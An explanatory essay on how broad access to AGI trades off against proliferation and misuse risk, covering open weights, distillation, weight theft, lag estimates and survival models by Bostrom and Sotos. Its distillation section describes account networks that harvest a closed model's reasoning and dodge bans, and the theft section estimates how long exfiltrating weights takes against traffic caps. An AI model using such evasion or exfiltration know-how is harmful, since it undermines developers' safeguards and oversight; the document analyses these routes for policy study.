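# Broad access to AGI, the risk of proliferation, and the chances of a peaceful transition to abundance

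## What is meant by access, proliferation and a post-scarcity transition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as skilled people. AGI and the machines it could direct might make most goods and services cheap enough for everyone to live well. The post-scarcity transition is the change from today's economy to that one. Does giving many people access to AGI make a peaceful transition more likely or less likely?

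AGI alone does not ensure abundance. Most people get their share of an economy's output by working. In *The Abundance Paradox*, Kalash argues that AGI would break this link between work and income. Output would depend on access to AGI systems, data and computing infrastructure, and the firms and states that control these would take a disproportionate share of the returns. Kalash considers mass unemployment and authoritarian control just as plausible as abundance. Access to AGI therefore affects both wealth and safety, and measures that improve one may worsen the other.

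Nobody has AGI in this full sense yet, but many people use its forerunners. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI also has more than two million business customers, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Few companies control the strongest models. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single capability index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, with 164 (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). Both companies keep those models on their own servers. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023, meaning the most capable at its time,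 has come from the United States. China dominates the models that anyone can download, and the best of these trail the frontier by some months.

### Four things that "access" can mean

Access to AI involves at least four quantities that people often argue about as if they were one: how many people may use a system, how many hold its weights, how many can develop new models, and how many copies of a system are running.

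Weights are the numbers that capture what a model has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026) and determine how it behaves. Whoever has the weights and enough compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training data and training pipeline to themselves (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

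The difference determines who can step in when something goes wrong. A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone uses it, cut people off, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and observes that the developer loses all of them over any weights that somebody else has downloaded. The new holder can strip out the safety features and pass the result on without the developer knowing. Tse and colleagues also stress that opening a model is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps its model closed can still open it later. That seems to be a reason to wait, but it is a weaker one if the holders of a closed model come to like the advantage it gives them, because in practice they would then keep it closed.

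A model can have far more users than holders. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, while one company controls the weights of the models behind it. The number of users can also fall and rise again while the weights stay with the same holder, as happened with Anthropic's newest models in 2026. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from them, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the models were available again by July 1.

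Kimi K3 is the opposite case. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled the model in July 2026, and within three days demand exceeded the company's computing capacity. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers but still planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, its download page on Hugging Face, and the news site NeuronFeed reports that serving it takes at least eight machines with eight graphics chips each. Someone with a home computer can therefore download the weights but has no practical way to run them. That person can still use Kimi K3 through a company that hosts it, but that company then controls the service.

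Holding a model does not make anyone a frontier developer either. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why some people objected to OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to be open. They assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with the algorithm could become a leading laboratory. Training a better model turned out to take enormous compute, and people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. "Improve" here must mean advancing the frontier, since many people retrain open models for their own purposes. The number of capable developers can still grow without any weights leaking, because a company can train its own model on the outputs of someone else's, a technique called distillation.

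A copy is one running instance of a model, and one set of weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that stay on all the time and act without prompting, each with its own cloud computer for tasks on the web. A subscriber who used to open a chatbot twice a day can now have an agent working in between, which means more copies running with the same number of users and holders. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The supply of AI labour can therefore grow without more people gaining access. The leading companies also do not own all the chips. Epoch AI notes that they do not use much of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic expanded theirs faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. Other organisations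 therefore have hardware to run the models they download.

Broad access means that most people and organisations can use AGI, even if they don't hold the system themselves. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, through release, theft, copying or independent development. ChatGPT, for example, is very widely accessible, but the system itself has not proliferated.

### Control and distribution

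In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and works backwards to the possible causes. Some of these are reasons for more control, which would mean keeping frontier models for governments and trusted parties, keeping AI research confidential and restricting open models. Others, above all the concentration of power, are reasons for more distribution, which would mean wide use of AI and openness about how governments and AI companies use it themselves. A measure against one bad outcome can make another more likely, and Barak does not expect good results from either extreme.

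The contrast is useful, but it bundles the four quantities together. Reserving frontier models for trusted parties cuts the number of users. Secrecy about research aims to limit the number of developers, and restrictions on open models aim to limit the number of holders. A government could do any one of these without the others. Distribution can be separated in the same way. Barak wants ordinary citizens and the press to have strong AI, and is glad that close to a billion people use ChatGPT, but relies on monitoring to keep such wide use safe, which requires somebody to host the model. The distribution Barak favors is therefore mostly of use, and a person could support all of it while opposing the release of any frontier model's weights.

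### The chance of success as a product

If measures reduce one danger but increase another, we need a way to judge the overall result. Success requires four things. First, nobody uses AI to cause a catastrophe, including a war fought with AI. Second, AI systems do not escape human control, acting against people's intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Third, no small group uses AI to gain a hold on a state or the economy that others cannot check. Fourth, most people get a real share of the gains. The first three correspond to Barak's main families of disaster. Barak includes extreme inequality under concentration of power, but it should be a separate condition because a country could keep its elections and still distribute the gains badly.

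The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M)\times P(C \mid M)\times P(F \mid M, C)\times P(S \mid M, C, F)$$

Here M stands for no misuse catastrophe, C for people keeping control of AI, F for freedom from a seizure of power, and S for widely shared gains. The conditions matter because the four may not be independent. For instance, Barak thinks a permanent underclass is untenable as long as democracy survives, because voters would force the government to act. If so, S is very likely given F. Kalash is less sure, because wealthy states may manage to redistribute while poorer ones come to depend on foreign AGI providers, whose profits their voters cannot tax.

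Here is a worked example. All the inputs are invented, and they serve only to show how the pieces fit together.

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a misuse catastrophe | 2% | 15% |
| Risk of loss of control | 10% | 15% |
| Risk of a seizure of power | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that gains are widely shared | 60% | 75% |
| Chance of success | 42% | 51% |

For narrow access, the product is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 0.42. For broad access, it is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.51. The result is higher for broad access here, even though its misuse risk is more than seven times as high.

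This result is easy to reverse. With everything else fixed, narrow access comes out ahead once the misuse risk under broad access passes about 30%. "Broad access" can mean that many people use AGI on monitored servers, where a 15% risk might be reasonable, or that many people hold the weights, where the risk might be 30% or more. Narrow access could also come out ahead with the misuse risk unchanged, but only if its risk of a seizure of power fell from 20% to below 3%.

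The last row of inputs, the sharing of gains, matters to the comparison. If success means only avoiding the three disasters, narrow access is slightly better, at 71% to 69%. Two people could therefore accept every risk estimate in the table and still disagree about access if only one of them counts an unequal but stable world as a success.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, it treats each condition as either met or failed, whereas Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of smaller troubles with no single cause. Second, the table compares two arrangements as if each would last. In Barak's sketch of a hot mess, terrorists use AI in an attack that falls well short of a catastrophe, and the US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. *Open Questions On Open Weights* likewise predicts that the first deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax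 mailing would be enough for the government to "ban everything". If they are right, a world that starts in the right-hand column may well move quickly to the left-hand one, under rules written in a panic. An estimate for broad access has to include that possibility, which would probably lower the 51%.

### Where the parties stand

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026. More than 270 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter which argues that open models spread the gains, keep markets competitive and help defenders, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Google signed it, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) remarked that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three companies depend.

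Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban. Anthropic's statement instead calls for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and for curbs on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation. Amodei fears most that an authoritarian state may train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Access to such a model would be very narrow, and restrictions on open weights would not prevent it.

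Others would decide model by model whether to release weights. *Beyond the Binary* proposes to tie each release to demonstrated safety, and the MAIAM paper would keep the weights of the most capable tier closed and leave the lower tiers open. Another proposal concerns the speed of development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Astral Codex Ten essay is the most relaxed about open weights. It doubts that they can last, but advises against using political capital to seek a ban before the first serious harm, partly because open models may be what separates "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs".

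All of these positions assume that somebody can control access. Barak doubts this for some of the most dangerous knowledge, such as advice on biological or chemical weapons. Barak argues that because open models are steadily improving, developers will not always be able to block such advice, and that a closed model's refusal mainly gives people time to build other defences.

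## How advanced AI spreads from one developer to many

A capability can spread from its first developer to others in several ways. Building an equivalent system may become cheap enough for them. The original developer, or a rival with a similar model, can publish weights. Competitors can train on the model's answers, thieves can copy the weights, employees can take the methods elsewhere, and outside researchers can work out the same methods independently. A measure that blocks one of these routes may not affect the others, partly because some routes give the new holder the weights and others give it the methods or the model's answers.

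### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. A frontier target is the most capable and costly systems at any given time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of performance, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive because the leading developers keep using more compute, but matching a level that somebody has already reached gets cheaper. Better algorithms need less compute for the same result, and better chips make that compute cost less.

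Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a training run costs $C_0$ today, the cost of matching its result after $t$ years is then

$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{6^{t}}$$

The cost of a $1 billion training run falls to about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three. Only a few companies and states can afford $1 billion, but thousands of organisations could pay $4.6 million.

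The calculation leaves out falling chip prices. If the price of computing also fell by 30% a year, the three-year figure would be about $1.6 million. The calculation also leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and the cost of running the finished model, all of which would raise the figure. And it assumes that the newcomer knows the better algorithms, some of which the leading companies keep secret. If the yearly gain were threefold instead, the cost after three years would be $37 million.

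Two real models show a similar fall in the compute needed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released the following January. The models score 150 and 148 on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error. Moonshot therefore roughly matched GPT-5's score less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. However, Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Moonshot may have saved some compute by training on American models' answers.

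Toner explains what this does to enforcement by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise have to become more invasive as they became less effective. Controls on the frontier don't have this problem, since a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide. Toner concludes that policy can at most delay the spread of a fixed capability, and that governments should use the delay, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences.

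AGI, as defined here, is a fixed level of capability, so even if only a few developers reach it first, the price of reaching it should then fall for everyone else. A small group could stay at the frontier, with the *best* AGI, for much longer.

### Published weights

Publishing a trained model is the quickest way to spread it widely, because anyone with enough hardware can then have the whole model. *Beyond the Binary* points out that a company can freely release a model that another company would consider too dangerous. When a model of a given capability becomes widely available therefore depends on the most permissive developer able to build one, even if every other developer declines to publish.

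Once a model's weights are published, the main remaining restraint is the licence. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, but requires larger businesses that sell access to it to have a separate agreement. Such a licence may restrain a cloud company with a legal department, but it seems unlikely to restrain a criminal or a foreign army. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence that forbade this.

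The hardware that a model like Kimi K3 needs is an obstacle only at first, because smaller models later match its performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that frontier performance reaches models that run on consumer graphics chips within a year.

### Distillation

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that distillation is a cheap way to transfer skills from a stronger "teacher" model to a "student" with little loss, and that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so any customer of the teacher's developer can try it. The customer needs a reasonably good model to start from, compute to train it, and a very large number of the teacher's answers. Answers that include the teacher's written reasoning are especially useful because they record how the teacher reached them.

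In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven developers (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, 23 million by Moonshot in the same period, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days. Alibaba's operators allegedly added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to set out its reasoning before answering, and then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on the results. Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as the work of its own model,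 Kimi.

On September 30, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The White House had already accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

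Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that China rejects the claims. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would settle the matter. Still, Anthropic can count the traffic on its own servers, and its account is detailed enough to make it very probable that some large campaigns took place. The counts don't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware also relays a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

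Developers can slow distillation by banning accounts and hiding the model's reasoning, but bans alone do little. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to avoid detection. Chinese developers can also buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations. Newer defences look more effective. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites Anthropic's early estimate that its latest safeguards cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. But the article also reports anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot then switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If so, Anthropic's safeguards mostly shifted the distillation to the next-best model.

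Distillation makes it harder to let many people use AGI while only a few developers have the model itself. A developer that asks a closed model the right questions through a few thousand accounts may be able to copy some of its abilities. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that AI companies must trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to access. A company can rule out distillation of its best model by not letting outsiders use it, but that also rules out broad access.

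### Theft, leaked methods and rediscovery

Theft gives the new holder the same model file that publication would, but without the wait. A thief can take today's best model, including one the developer has never sold, and then publish it. The thief has to get in, through a security flaw or with an insider's help, and get the file out. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could send it in a little over six hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take 26 days, giving guards much longer to notice, but the cap wouldn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a drive.

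Training methods are much smaller than model weights, and a better technique may fit on a few pages or in the head of an employee who changes jobs. Developers also publish many methods themselves, as Moonshot did in the technical report it released with Kimi K3's weights. A leaked method makes a model cheaper to train but doesn't supply the model itself, so it is worth most to an organisation that already has plenty of chips. Secrecy can slow these leaks, but it also stops the developer's own researchers from learning from each other.

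Secrecy can't stop other people from having the same idea. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption method that GCHQ kept secret. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it independently at MIT in 1977. Rediscovery is easier in AI, because every announcement of a new ability shows competitors that it is possible. It still takes skilled researchers and a lot of compute, and probably only limits on compute would slow it much. Of the ways a newcomer can get an advanced model, rediscovery also leaves it best placed to build the next one, because it has learned how to make one.

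### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models shows how quickly these routes work in combination. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on Epoch's index. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score, not just a statistically similar one.

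For each open-weight release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day the weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Government institutes run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

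| Measured by | Skill | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
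| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Older estimates of the lag are out of date. *Beyond the Binary* cites one from 2024 of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In cyber skills, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Its latest result is clearly shorter, but Epoch AI's October figure for GLM-5.3 suggests that the lag may have stopped shrinking.

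Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on a public index, while CAISI put it six months behind. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, which fits this suspicion. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On three public mathematics tests, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or came within about two points of it. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Private tests are the better guide to the capabilities a new holder gets, and they point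 to a general lag of six months or more rather than three.

The published figures may also be too low because they are measured from the date a closed model goes on sale, and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

How Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models depends on which skill is measured. Within a day of its launch in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in user comparisons run by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented this result as a reset of the AI race. But its developer, Moonshot, said the model still trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

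Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company, but it might be able to break into a small, badly protected one.

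The gap can be much smaller in biology, another dangerous field. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that in 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. A general lag of six months therefore doesn't guarantee a similar lag for any particular harm.

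The same lag in months can also mean very different gaps in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time people need for it. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If it doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and makes the same point by calling the months "denser now".

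### What a new holder still lacks

An organisation that obtains an AGI's weights still needs chips to run it. Suppose two organisations have the same AGI, one with 64 chips and the other with 640,000. The second can run 10,000 times as many copies. If each copy does the work of a skilled person, the first has the equivalent of a small office's staff, and the second has the equivalent of a large country's industrial workforce. Renting more chips may be difficult, because demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even states can be short of chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a large and growing Chinese compute deficit, which American export controls helped create and distillation partly offsets.

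Developers also usually don't release the data and the training recipe. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found none that supplied its full data recipe. Someone who downloads such a model therefore can't rebuild it from scratch. The model also falls further behind as the frontier advances. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Anyone who relies on downloads has to wait for the publisher's next release, and the publisher may decide not to make one.

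These limits make it hard for a new holder to become a frontier developer or to run an AI workforce to rival a large company's. They do much less to stop a person who needs to run only a few copies for a few hours. At advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

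## How misuse risk grows with the number of people who have access

Since scarce chips do little to prevent misuse, the risk depends mainly on how many people can get a dangerous capability and how many of them would use it. Very few people want to kill strangers on a huge scale, but a large enough group will include someone who does.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

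In his example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students would have tried to guess the reason. It could also have seized batteries and glass, but some people would have hidden theirs. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would have done the same.

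Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes by small groups virtually impossible. The world can't reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The remedies in the paper, much stronger policing and global governance, address the first two features. Bostrom leaves open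 whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would get worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same group could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. A bomb that destroys one city could also devastate civilisation if anybody could build it in an afternoon, since hundreds of people would do so. A level of access that is tolerable for one AI capability may therefore be disastrous for another. Even a few thousand users may be too many if the capability lets them start a pandemic, whereas a billion people using an assistant to write scam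 emails would be a nuisance.

Bostrom also describes dangers that don't require wide access, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever great power strikes first. Limiting AI to a few actors would not remove these dangers.

### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, put numbers on the danger from many hands. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, assumes that $N$ people can each end civilisation, that each has the same probability $p$ of doing so in any year, and that they act independently. The chance that a given person does nothing in a year is $1-p$. The chance that all $N$ people do nothing for $t$ years is then

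$$S(t)=(1-p)^{Nt}\approx e^{-Npt}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. The median survival time is the $t$ at which $S(t)$ equals one half:

$$t_{1/2}\approx\frac{\ln 2}{Np}$$

Doubling the number of capable people halves the time, and so does doubling the chance that each of them acts.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, tries two values of $N$, both with $p$ at one in a million. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them could make a civilisation-ending plague, median survival would be 3.8 years. If the project also required a billion dollars, $N$ would fall to 2,755, Sotos's count of people and families with that much money, and median survival would rise to 251 years. The same formula still gives a 5% chance of collapse within 19 years in that case.

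The value of $p$ is an assumption, and the larger $N$ is a count of authors, whether or not they have shown that they could make such a plague. The last twenty years offer a rough test.

| Capable people | Yearly chance per person | Median survival | Chance of 20 years without a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3.8 years | 2.7% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 38 years | 70% |
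| 2,755 | 1 in 1 million | 251 years | 95% |

No such collapse has happened, so the first row is probably wrong. Either far fewer people have the ability or they are far less likely to use it. This evidence is weaker if the 180,000 became capable only around the end of 2015, because even if the first row were right, there would be about a 14% chance of eleven years without a collapse. The second row would still be alarming, and twenty years without a collapse is what we would expect if it were right, so we can't use the record to distinguish a fairly safe world from one with a few decades left.

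The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing at all. He replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 Overcoming Bias post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology, he notes, believe that guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had not seen a data series showing this trend for any of them. The post also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, that heavier weapons need big support teams, and that damage by small actors shows no strong trend. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because a policy built around an extreme scenario may go badly, and one can imagine equally extreme scenarios in which governments have too much power.

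This is a good reply to anyone who says that the trend is already visible, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a black ball might come without a trend before it. Sandberg's remark about support teams is now also a reason for concern. If the need for a skilled team has kept heavy weapons away from individuals, a technology that supplies skilled labour could remove part of that obstacle.

### When people differ and attempts fail

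Sotos's formula uses the same $p$ for everyone. If people differ, the total risk depends on the sum of their individual chances, and one person can account for most of it. Sotos calculates that if one of the 2,755 people had a $p$ of 15% a year, median survival would fall from 251 years to 4.2. That person would add about sixty times as much risk as all the others together. Most of the protection from narrow access would then come from excluding a few people, and a policy that halved $N$ at random would have an even chance of leaving the most dangerous person with access.

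The 2018 paper also says that any spread of $p$ around its average shortens survival. This is true when $p$ differs between people, though the effect is tiny if every individual chance is small. It is false when everybody has the same $p$ and we are uncertain what it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that $p$ is zero, perhaps because the plague is impossible to make, and a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000. The average is still one in a million. But with 180,000 people, the chance of surviving 20 years is about 90%, compared with 2.7% if $p$ were known to be one in a million. Using an average estimate of $p$ can therefore make a forecast far too gloomy if the experts behind the estimate disagree about whether the plague can be made.

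Sotos also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred did, $p$ would fall a hundredfold and the 3.8 years would become about 385. Attempts often fail in practice. Bostrom mentions that both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither came close to getting one that could end civilisation.

People also rarely have both the skill and the intent to carry out a mass killing. Suppose that 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are bent on mass killing, and that 180,000 have the skill. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 180,000 × 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.2, so most likely nobody has both. The real number may be even lower, because scientific training takes years, puts people among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and gives them a career to lose.

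### How AI could raise both numbers

AI threatens this separation of skill from intent. If it gave the necessary skill to 80 million people, one in a hundred, the same calculation would put the expected overlap at 100 people instead of 0.2. The newcomers would also be more dangerous on average than the scientists, since they would not have gone through the training that filters people out. So $p$ would rise along with $N$. It would rise further if AI made attempts more likely to succeed, or let one person do what used to take five, since there would be no accomplices who might reveal the plan.

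The speed of the spread matters as well. Sotos gives a version of the model in which $N$ grows at a continuous yearly rate $r$:

$$t_{1/2}^{\text{growing}}=\frac{\ln(1+r\,t_{1/2})}{r}$$

In the mildest case, there are 2,755 capable people and median survival is 251 years. If the number of capable people doubled every year, which is an invented rate, median survival would fall to about seven and a half years.

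The model also shows how low each person's risk must be to keep the total acceptable. If a society will accept a 15% risk of a misuse catastrophe over 20 years, $Np$ must stay below about 0.008 a year. With 180,000 capable people, each person's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe can be at most about one in 22 million. With a billion, the limit is about one in 120 billion, which no large group of people is likely to meet. Access for a billion people can be safe only if almost none of them can cause a catastrophe even with the AI's help, whether because the work stays hard, the company running the model blocks misuse, or defences stop the attack.

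### How far AI helps in biology

Controlled trials have tested whether AI models make dangerous tasks easier. In one, reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had small groups write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups with only internet access scored 25% on average, and groups that also had the model scored 63%.

Making a plan is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, and had them attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its advantage at 1.4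 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it can't rule out a considerable one. Lack of knowledge about what to do was evidently not the main obstacle for beginners in the laboratory in mid-2025.

Anthropic says that its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. Its newest models therefore refuse a wide range of biological requests.

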